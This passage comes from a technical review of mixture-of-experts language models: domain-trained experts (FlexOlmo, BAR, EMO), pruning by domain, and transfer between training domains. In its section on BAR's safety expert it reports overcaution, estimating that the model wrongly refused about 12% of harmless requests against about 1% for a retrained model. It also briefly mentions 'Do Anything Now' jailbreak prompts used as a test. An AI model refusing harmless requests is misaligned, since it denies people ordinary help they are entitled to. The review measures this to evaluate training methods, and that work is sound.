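Other disagreements concern what the models do, and experiments could settle them. One is whether routing depends mainly on the token or heavily on context. If poor training explains the OpenMoE result, the dependence on context should grow as a model trains. Another is whether a short label covers most of an expert's work, as Herbst and colleagues suggest, or only the peaks, as the bundles in *RouterInterp* imply. Both groups studied OLMoE, so one could test this by applying the labels to a random sample of all the tokens each expert processes. Testing the claim by Do and colleagues would take only two runs, one with random experts and one with experts from the wrong subject.

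The most important dispute for dividing a model by subject is whether removing a group of experts can damage one subject and spare the rest. The evidence from ordinary models is thin and mostly negative. The clearest positive result comes from a single model, Command A+, and the only group that clearly passed this test was for a language rather than a subject.

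## Training experts to follow domains

Ordinary training rarely divides experts by subject cleanly enough for a developer to keep one subject and drop the rest, so some developers deliberately train experts to match domains. One way is to choose the domains in advance, sort the training text by domain and train a separate set of experts on each part. Another is to leave the text unsorted and change the training rule so that similar documents come to use the same experts, which lets the domains emerge during training. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and several universities used the first method for their FlexOlmo and BAR models and the second for EMO.

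### Domains that people assign

Assigning domains to experts is the older idea. DEMix gave each labelled domain its own feed-forward networks. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) trained several copies of one model, each on one domain, then averaged their predictions or their parameters. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) also trained copies separately, but then used their feed-forward networks as the experts of a single model. It averaged the remaining parameters and trained the whole model further so that the router could learn to use the experts.

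*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) points out that DEMix and Branch-Train-MiX both require someone to train on all the domains' text together. A hospital and a newspaper therefore can't use either method to contribute to a shared model without handing over their archives. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by removing the joint training step.

Shi and colleagues started from a dense 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner turns this model into a small mixture of experts with two feed-forward networks per layer, both copies of the public one. One copy stays frozen, as do attention and the other shared parameters. Training on the owner's text changes only the second copy and its entry in the router. The paper's "math expert" is therefore a set of 32 feed-forward networks, one in each layer, trained together. All owners train their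 experts alongside the same frozen network, which keeps the experts compatible with it and, indirectly, with each other.

The router is harder to build this way, because an ordinary router learns by comparing all the experts on all kinds of text. In FlexOlmo, each owner supplies only the vector $e_i$ for their own expert. It starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a document is about, and training then adjusts it. Joining the experts means stacking these vectors into one router. During training, though, each private expert has competed only with the public one and never with another private expert. Shi and colleagues compensate by adding a negative number $b_i$ to each private expert's score, so that it beats the public expert only if

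$$e_i \cdot u_t + b_i > e_{\text{public}} \cdot u_t.$$

They can also tune the finished router briefly on public documents that resemble the private ones.

They tested the method on seven collections that stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The joined model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token, with four of its eight experts active. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. (The abstract gives the average improvement over the public model as 41%. These two averages differ by 24%.)

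A smaller version with four experts, which kept the data apart, averaged 47.8, below the 51.5 of an ordinary mixture of experts that trained on all the data together with twice the computation. With the same computation as the four-expert version, the ordinary model could train on only half the data and averaged 46.3. Without the frozen public network, the four-expert version averaged only 38.8. A dispatcher that sent each request to one of the separately trained models did little better, averaging 40.0 or 40.8 depending on the language model used for dispatching.

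FlexOlmo also makes it possible to delete everything the model learned from a private collection, which can't be done with an ordinary model. Training on the private news articles changed only the news expert and its router vector, so deleting those two parts is enough. When Shi and colleagues did this, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same on other tasks. Most groups of experts in Command A+ failed a similar test.

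News is an easy case, however. The researchers filtered news out of the public model's training text, and the model still scored 76.0 at writing news, against 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Removing the news data therefore removes little of that ability. Mathematics would be a more revealing test, because the score there rises from 8.2 to 48.5.

### Post-training one domain at a time

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model to make it useful. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continue with reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training reinforces those a program can verify as correct. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extend the FlexOlmo approach to these stages with a method called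 Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR). They took a 7-billion-parameter model already post-trained for chat and added mathematics, code, tool use (calling outside programs) and safety. The procedure has four steps.

1. *Pair a frozen expert with a trainable one.* For each domain, the developers build a model with two experts per layer. The frozen "anchor" holds the feed-forward networks of the starting model. The trainable expert begins from an earlier version, before post-training.

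2. *Unfreeze the shared parameters gradually.* Mathematics and code first go through mid-training, which is further pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens from the domain, and this changes only the trainable expert. Supervised fine-tuning also changes the embeddings and the output layer. Reinforcement learning changes all the shared parameters, including attention. Tool use and safety go through supervised fine-tuning only.

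3. *Merge.* The four trained experts and the anchor become the five experts of one model. The four training runs have changed the shared parameters in different ways, so the developers average them.

4. *Train the router.* With everything else frozen, the router learns from 5% of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from all the domains.

The second step departs from FlexOlmo because freezing the shared parameters did not work. When Morrison and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on mathematics with those parameters frozen, the reward stayed flat throughout. Similarly, with the embeddings and output layer frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, about the same as a model with no tool training (19.6). Unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4, because the model could then learn the new tokens that mark a tool call.

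Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can hold, while post-training changes behaviour, including what the model attends to. Ai2's announcement, *Train separately, merge together*, lists safety constraints among the behaviours that need changes to shared parameters. BAR's safety expert supports this only in part, because it scored 94.6 out of 100 on safety with attention frozen during training. Any shared changes it needed were therefore in the embeddings and the output layer.

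Unfreezing also means that experts cannot be removed as cleanly as in FlexOlmo. After the averaging, the attention layers contain some of what the model learned from mathematics and code, so deleting the mathematics expert would not remove everything the model learned from mathematics.

### What BAR gains from separate training

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with several other ways of adding the same four domains. The overall score is the average of seven categories, the five below plus knowledge and reasoning.

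| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR, all five experts active | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Full retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

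BAR scored 1.3 points higher than retraining with post-training only, but it also had mid-training on mathematics and code, which the retrained model lacked, and it is much larger. FlexOlmo, which has the same basic architecture, has 37 billion parameters with eight experts and 20 billion with four, which implies about 4.25 billion per expert and 3 billion shared. By that estimate, BAR has about 24 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, while the retrained models have about 7 billion. Full retraining is the fairer comparison because it includes the same stages as BAR, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR with less than a third of the parameters.

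BAR's lead over Branch-Train-MiX comes entirely from code, since both average about 49 over the other six categories. Morrison and colleagues attribute the lead to BAR's frozen anchor, which keeps the experts from diverging. But that explanation should also apply to mathematics and tool use, where Branch-Train-MiX did better.

The stronger argument for BAR is that developers can upgrade one expert at a time. When the researchers replaced an older code expert with one trained with newer data and reinforcement learning, the combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category moved by more than 2 points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, again with little effect elsewhere. Each upgrade required training only one expert and the router. BAR's total training compute grows in proportion to the number of domains,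 whereas with full retraining it grows roughly with the square of that number, because adding a domain means processing all the earlier ones again. Replacing BAR's starting model, however, still means retraining every expert.

Ai2 describes the experts as not interfering with one another. The category averages support this, since mathematics fell only from 57.9 to 56.2 as the researchers added code, tool use and safety. But that average combines a rise from 75.8 to 80.8 on GSM8k, a set of school problems, with a fall from 40.0 to 31.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chat also fell about 10 points below the starting model, even though the anchor still contains that model's unchanged feed-forward networks.

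How much general ability the model keeps depends heavily on the fine-tuning examples. When the mathematics expert learned only from mathematics examples, the two-expert model containing it had an overall score of 25.8 after fine-tuning, below the starting model. With general examples mixed in, the score was 36.8. So even an expert for one domain needs text from outside it to work well.

### A separate safety expert

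Safety is an unusual choice of domain, because harmful requests can concern any subject. The safety expert learned from examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Adding it to a model that already had the other three trained experts raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. The safety expert and the anchor together, without the other three experts, scored 94.6, so the merge lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

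The safety score averages five tests, one of which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The safety expert raised the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 62.8 to 90.0, and on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its rules, from 72.0 to 97.0. On the harmless requests, the score fell from 98.8 to 88.0. The model that Morrison and colleagues retrained on all four domains together, without mid-training, scored 87.5 on HarmBench and 98.8 on the harmless requests. If the scores on harmless requests are read as the share answered, BAR wrongly refused about 12% and the retrained model about 1%.

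The researchers argue that in a conventional training sequence, later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens earlier safety training, and that using separate experts avoids this. The retrained models' safety averages of 92.8 and 90.4 are consistent with this argument, but the gap to BAR is small, and a single average does not show the difference in wrong refusals.

Some of the model's safety behaviour comes from data that every expert shares, so the safety expert does not hold all of it. The mathematics expert, paired with the anchor, scored 43.2 on safety when fine-tuned only on mathematics examples and 72.7 when general examples were mixed in.

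### Why BAR needs most of its experts at once

A model with cleanly separated experts should need only two of them for a mathematics problem, the mathematics expert and perhaps the anchor. On their own, that pair scored 57.9 on mathematics. Morrison and colleagues also varied how many experts the finished five-expert model uses for each token, training the router again for each setting:

| Active experts | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
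|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

With two active experts, the mathematics score is no better than the starting model's 23.6, even though one of the model's experts can reach 57.9 when paired with the anchor. Ai2 presents the result with four active experts as a sign that not every expert has to be active. The drop with three seems more important for judging how separate the experts are.

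The fall has at least two possible explanations. The router may often leave out the mathematics expert when it can pick only two or three, which would be a problem with the routing rather than the separation of the experts. The experts may also have come to depend on one another's outputs after the merge, so that they are not really separate. Averaging the shared parameters is not enough to explain the fall, since the same averaged parameters work well when five experts are active. Deleting the code, tool-use and safety experts from the finished model and testing it on mathematics could distinguish the two explanations. Morrison and colleagues report adding experts one at a time but not deleting them afterwards. They expect that splitting each expert into smaller ones would let the model run with fewer active parameters.

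For now, the separation helps the developers who maintain the merged model, but it doesn't let a user run only the mathematics part.

### Domains that emerge from documents

Training experts on assigned domains requires a label for every piece of training text, and labels can be ambiguous. A paper on the statistics of drug trials could count as mathematics, medicine or academic writing. Choosing the domains in advance also fixes the model's structure before anyone knows what users will want. In EMO, Wang and colleagues use document boundaries instead of labels. They make all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Because most documents stay within one domain, experts that are useful for the same kind of document should end up being used together.

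During training, the router first scores every expert for every token as usual. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the score of expert $i$ for token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest average score over the document:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the largest } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t}.$$

Experts outside the pool then get a score of zero, and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1:

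$$\hat{s}_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} s_{j,t}} \ \text{ if } i \in \mathcal{D}, \qquad \hat{s}_{i,t} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Each token uses the $k$ experts with the highest rescaled scores, and these scores also weight the experts' outputs.

For example, suppose a document has three tokens and a layer has four experts, with $d$ = 2 and $k$ = 1. The experts' scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first token, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the second, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 for the third. Their averages are 0.40, 0.27, 0.10 and 0.23, so the pool consists of experts 1 and 2. An ordinary model would send the third token to expert 4. Here, the token's scores for the two experts in the pool are rescaled to 0.25 and 0.75, and it goes to expert 2. Expert 2 is therefore trained on a token that it would not otherwise have received, and the whole document stays within the same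 two experts.

Load balancing over small batches would conflict with this rule, so Wang and colleagues used Qiu and colleagues' global balancing instead. Each document can then use only a few experts, as long as different documents use different ones. Training became more stable, with fewer sudden jumps in the size of the updates.

Models trained with a fixed pool size adapted to that size. In shorter training runs with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, when it ran with 32 experts, but 33.6 with all 128 available. Wang and colleagues then drew the pool size $d$ at random for every document, from 8 up to the full number of experts that the router can choose. This raised the scores to 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all of them.

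The final model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, one of which is always active. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same architecture and data.

### What the emergent groups contain

To see what the experts had specialised in, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by which experts processed them. An AI coding tool then wrote a short description of each cluster. In the standard model, the clusters had descriptions such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, the descriptions included health, US politics and elections, news reporting, and reviews of films and music.

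Part of this follows from the training rule, which forces the tokens of one document into one pool. The finding is that separate articles about health also tend to use the same pool, which the rule does not require. Documents can share a kind of writing as well as a subject, as the labels "news reporting" and "reviews" show, so someone who wants an expert subset for film history, for example, may get experts for reviewing films.

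The researchers also compared expert use across 24 human-defined domains in a large collection of web documents. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern of use, most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Related domains still had more similar patterns than unrelated ones. The early layers showed little domain structure in either model.

As a complete model, EMO comes close to the standard one:

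| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice sets, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering sets, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8k | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five tests, so the structure probably lowers performance slightly, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching.

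### How well the subsets work

The main test was whether a subset of experts could handle a domain on its own. Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into 17 categories, such as law, physics and health, and tested a separate subset on each. Averaged over the domains, EMO lost about 1 point when using only a quarter of its experts and about 3 points when using an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points with the same fractions.

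These differences are hard to judge without the level of chance. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and EMO's 42.8% is only 17.8 points above that. The share of its real performance that a subset loses is

$$\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{subset}}}{A_{\text{full}} - 25},$$

where $A$ is accuracy in percent. The table applies this to EMO and to another model described below, which began as a standard model and switched to document pools only in its final phase of training.

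| Experts kept | EMO, accuracy on MMLU | Share of above-chance score lost | Late switch, accuracy on MMLU | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | – | 42.3 | – |
| 64 | 42.5 | 2% | 41.3 | 6% |
| 32 | 41.4 | 8% | 38.8 | 20% |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16% | 35.4 | 40% |
| 8 | 36.1 | 38% | 32.1 | 59% |

A loss of "about 3 points" is thus a sixth of EMO's full score above chance. If the standard model's losses of 10 and 15 points are taken as losses on MMLU, it loses 57% and 86% of its score above chance, and its smaller subset is barely better than guessing. Subtracting chance makes EMO's losses look larger, but it also makes its advantage over ordinary training clearer.

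On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing scores about 10%, EMO's score fell from 18.5% to 17.6% with 32 experts and 16.6% with 16. These drops are about 11% and 22% of its original margin above chance. GSM8k requires written answers, so guessing hardly helps. EMO solved 12.0% of the problems with all its experts, 12.2% with 16 and 6.9% with 8. But EMO is a weak model, and easy problems may need fewer experts than hard ones, so it remains an open question whether a model that solves most of such problems could lose seven-eighths of its experts with as little loss in accuracy.

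A single sample question, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was enough to choose a good subset of experts. The subsets also compared well with small models trained from scratch. In the shorter training runs, 32 experts taken from EMO matched or outperformed a model trained with only 32 experts.

However, in MMLU's catch-all category, "other", which has no clear domain and makes up about 8% of the test questions, the subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages. They see the weakness as evidence that abilities are localised in EMO, which is reasonable, but it is also a practical limit because users don't always keep to one domain.

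The late-switch model in the table tests whether developers could convert a model they already have. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its first 1 trillion training tokens and applied document pools only during the final 50 billion, about a twentieth of the training. The late-switch model's subsets did clearly worse than EMO's but much better than the standard model's. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-expert subset of EMO and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but still did worse than the fine-tuned subset alone.

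### Pruning ordinary models by domain

EMO's advantage depends on how badly ordinary models perform when developers remove some of their experts, and larger models perform less badly. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) removed experts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and from DeepSeek-V3-0324, which answers without long reasoning. In both models, the router can choose from 256 experts per layer, and neither model was specially trained to group them by domain.

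Their method, EASY-EP, runs 25 sample questions from a domain through the full model, together with the model's own answers. It then scores each expert by

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(u_t, h'_t)\bigr).$$

The first two factors are the router's weight for the expert and the size of the expert's output. Output size is included because an expert with a large weight may still contribute little. The last factor gives more importance to tokens whose hidden state changes direction when the chosen experts' outputs are added to it. The developer keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the others.

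With only half of its experts, chosen separately for each test's domain, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6 over eight tests, against 67.2 for the full model. The smaller model fits on one server with eight graphics processors, where the full model needed two such servers, and it produced about three times as much text for the same amount of hardware. Ranking experts only by the router's weights lowered the average to 56.5, and keeping a random half lowered it to 17.4.

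With a quarter of the experts, DeepSeek-R1's average fell to 45.2, while DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 54.1 to 49.2. DeepSeek-R1's losses varied widely by subject. Its score fell from 77.1 to 72.8 on a mathematics competition but from 92.7 to 26.6 on medical licensing questions. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages the ability of reasoning models to write long answers, though that would not explain why the mathematics score fell so little.

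The claim that ordinary models break when cut to a quarter of their experts is therefore too general. It holds for the standard model that Wang and colleagues trained, even when they chose its experts with EASY-EP. But DeepSeek-V3 lost only about a tenth of its score at the same fraction, similar to EMO's 8% loss on MMLU, measured above chance. A quarter of DeepSeek-V3's experts still contains more than 150 billion parameters, though, and such a large model may have more spare capacity. Testing document pools at that scale would show whether EMO's method helps there.

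The definition of the domain also matters for pruning. When Dong and colleagues used competition problems and DeepSeek-R1's own solutions to choose which half of its experts to keep, the pruned model scored 79.2 on new competition problems. It scored 29.3 when they chose the experts using mathematical text like that in pretraining data, and zero when they used general web text. The experts that matter here serve step-by-step problem solving more than mathematics in general. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that which neurons are important depends on format as well as subject.

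Pruned models also keep much of their ability outside the domain used to select their experts. The table shows how DeepSeek-R1 performs on other domains with only the half of its experts selected for one domain.

| Experts selected for | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Medical licensing | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts kept | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
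| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |

A firm that wants a smaller programming model might accept these losses. But for someone who wants a mathematics model that cannot program, a programming score of 46.1 is too high, since it is nearly three-quarters of the full model's score. A subset that is sufficient for its own domain can still retain much of the full model's ability in other domains.

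Deleting a domain's experts gives a similar result. Dong and colleagues compared three domains and deleted the experts that ranked in the top half for only one of them. Without the experts exclusive to mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 77.1 to 67.3 on competition problems. Without the science ones, it fell from 70.9 to 59.1 on science, and without the programming ones, from 63.3 to 55.7 on programming. Scores outside the affected domain changed by less than 2.5 points. These experts therefore matter mainly to their own subject, a better result than for most groups in Command A+. But the model kept more than 80% of its score in each subject, so the experts that several domains share hold most of the ability. Wang and colleagues tested EMO only by keeping a domain's experts, not by deleting them, so it is unknown whether it would lose its mathematical ability without its mathematics experts.

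## What training in one domain gives to another

DeepSeek-R1 relies mostly on experts that serve several domains, so it may have learned much of what it uses for one subject from text about others. If a model learns part of its medical reasoning from mathematics and code, one trained only on medicine will lack that part, and its developers will have to supply it some other way.

### Transfer, interference and forgetting

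Transfer from domain $A$ to domain $B$ is the change in a model's score on $B$ after training on $A$:

$$T_{A \to B} = S_B(\text{after training on } A) - S_B(\text{before}).$$

Transfer is positive when training in one domain raises the score in another. Bad behaviour learned in a narrow domain can also spread to others.

Interference means that a model learns $B$ less well because it also trains on $A$. This can happen because $A$ uses part of a fixed training budget, or because the two domains pull the same parameters in different directions. A bigger budget would not necessarily fix the second problem.

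Forgetting is the loss of an ability the model already had. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a related effect, rigidity, in which training on one domain limits what later training on another can achieve. A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. In the opposite order, the loss in mathematics was only 1.3 points.

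It also matters whether a domain supplies knowledge or skill. A model that has never read which receptor a virus binds to can't work it out by reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning is a skill, which a model could learn from proofs, programs or legal arguments. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found signs of this difference using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. Documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning question tended to influence answers to others that required the same procedure with different numbers. For factual questions, the influence varied more from document to document. A medical model may therefore need medical text for its facts but could learn some of its reasoning from other text.

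### Code in pretraining

Developers had long suspected that training on code helps models with more than programming. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining six small models, each with 470 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens per model and varying the share of code from none to all.

The model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning in ordinary language than the model trained without code, and 3.4% lower on world knowledge. With 75% code, reasoning held up but knowledge fell by 31%. With only code, reasoning fell by 18% and knowledge by 86%. These results probably exaggerate the contrast between reasoning and knowledge a little, because guessing earns part of the score on many of the reasoning tests but not on the knowledge tests.

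Another comparison in the paper holds the total amount of training constant. One model trained on 400 billion tokens of ordinary text, and another trained on 200 billion tokens of code followed by 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. The model that started with code was 8.8% better at reasoning but, by the paper's figures, about 14% worse on knowledge.

More recent work with far more data suggests the opposite. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, pretrained mixture-of-experts models on a collection of 10 trillion tokens, with and without "pure code", meaning standalone programs stripped of comments and explanations. When they left out the code, they used more of all the other text to keep the total the same. The model with code scored 14% lower on average on mathematics tests. It did about as well on GSM8k but 23% worse on MATH and 47% worse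 on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. These seem to be relative changes, so a drop of a few points can be a large percentage on a test where scores are low.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of code. They kept text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, in both versions. Aryabumi and colleagues counted as code markup languages such as HTML and Markdown, which contain a lot of ordinary text. On this account, the benefit to other domains comes from the explanations rather than from the programs alone.

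The text that replaced the code also matters. If code makes up 20% of a collection, removing it leaves room for 25% more of everything else, including mathematics. The model without code was therefore trained on more mathematics. In the older study, general text replaced the code. Zhao and colleagues show that pure code is less useful for hard mathematics than the rest of their mixture, so including it lowers performance on hard mathematics when the training budget is fixed, but they do not show that learning to program damages mathematical ability.

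They also looked for training text that improves mathematics without harming programming. They used a simple classifier, trained to recognise code, to pick out mathematical texts with a code-like structure, and replaced part of the ordinary mathematics text with them. Mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, and programming scores fell by about 1%. The chosen texts were about five times as long as ordinary ones from the MATH collection, so the extra detail may explain some of the gain. Still, structure does seem to matter. In the 3,331 fine-tuning runs of *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), disrupting the structure of code lowered scores, especially in mathematics and programming, while suitable abstract versions of the code worked as well as the original.

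The effect of one domain on another can also depend on the direction of transfer and the test used. Zhao and colleagues found that mathematical text raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one data source at a time from the training of models with under a billion parameters and found that code helped mathematics more than mathematics helped code. It also found that general web text helped connect the different domains.

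### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Much of the recent evidence concerns post-training, where developers have often used mathematics because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet been post-trained, on mathematics problems in two ways, by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions and by reinforcement learning.

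| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning tasks, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

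Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but imitation halved its score on non-reasoning tasks such as conversation and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 published models. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices and internal states less, which may be why the model forgot less.

Not all of the improvement in other domains is transfer of reasoning. Both methods raised the planning score from 10.7 to more than 65, which suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the required form. Reinforcement learning on mathematics added only 2.6 points in medicine, the test closest to the hospital's problem. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) supports this result, finding that difficult medical questions benefit more from added medical knowledge, while mathematics depends more on better reasoning.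 The reasoning a medicine-only model would miss may therefore matter less for examination questions than the general argument for transfer implies.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reduces the problem of answer format by starting from a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned from 14 million example answers in several domains. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on five domains separately and on all five together:

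| Further training on | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 50.3 |
| Programming | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 59.1 |
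| All five | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 60.7 |

Mathematics training improved science performance more than science training did, but it also used about four times as much computation. Tool use improved only when the training included it. The other domains contain no tool calls, so a model can't learn from them how to make one.

### Learning a skill or bringing it out

Training in other domains seems to improve mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, one each on mathematics, science, logic problems and puzzles, with 5,000 examples per domain. All four gained 18 to 26 percentage points on MATH500, a selection of competition problems. But on the logic test, the version trained on logic reached 98%, while the others stayed between 26% and 33%.

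Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar division across six domains in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other domains. Logic, predicting the behaviour of programs and answering questions about tables mostly needed training on their own examples. Both research groups suggest that pretraining explains the difference, because the models had already seen a lot of mathematics and little of the rest. Reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task could then bring out existing mathematical ability. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), even reinforcement learning on chat requests improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

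Cheng and colleagues tested whether training had given models new abilities by allowing them many attempts at each problem. With 64 attempts, their untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved as many AIME problems as the trained one, so training had mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On one type of logic puzzle, though, training let the model solve problems that the untrained one did not solve. The trained 32-billion-parameter model also stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME, however many attempts the researchers allowed.

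These results show that a model pretrained on a wide range of text can improve at mathematics with little further mathematical training. They are not evidence that a model could learn mathematics from logic puzzles alone. A model pretrained only on logic would have no mathematical ability for later training to bring out.

### When other domains do harm

The order of training can undo some of the benefit. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its accuracy on GPQA fell from 38.3% after the science training to 25.4% after the mathematics training. GPQA questions have four options, so the final score was about what guessing would give. Training in the opposite order raised accuracy to 40.8%, higher than science alone. The model trained on mathematics last might have forgotten how to use its scientific knowledge, or only how to present an answer to a multiple-choice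 question. Both seem more likely than further mathematics training causing such a large loss of facts. The result is equally bad for a user, but a developer could fix a problem with presenting answers far more easily.

Training on harder problems in one domain can also make a model worse in another. Cheng and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics problems with training on a more difficult selection. The model trained on the difficult selection scored higher on AIME (21.7 against 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a test of basic programming (73.1 against 82.3).

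Training on several domains at once avoids much of this. Yang and colleagues' model trained on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic scored 80.4, 40.0 and 95.4 on the three, against 82.8, 38.3 and 88.1 for models trained on each alone. In *To Mix or To Merge*, five separately trained models average 60.2 across nine tests when each is tested only in its own domain. The single model trained on all the domains averages 61.2 on the same tests and took 64% of the computing time. But *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that mixing can produce uneven gains and even destabilise training, with losses that depend strongly on the domain. Interference is a practical problem that depends on the data and the training method, and the evidence so far gives no general reason to train on domains separately.

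### Three ways to make a specialist

A developer can build a specialist by training a model from scratch on one domain, by adapting a generalist, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a generalist's answers.

Training a specialist from scratch gives up all transfer from other domains. Seto, Ablin and colleagues measured this loss in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026). They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 domains by meaning and trained one model for each. In some runs, all 16 began as copies of a model already trained on text from every domain. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, specialists without this shared phase did much worse than a single model trained on all the text. Part of the reason is that 120 billion tokens divided among 16 models leaves only 7.5 billion for each. But for the smallest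 models, with 125 million parameters, skipping the shared phase worked best.

Adapting a generalist keeps what it has learned, at least if the adaptation doesn't cause much forgetting. The total number of training tokens for a family of $K$ specialists is

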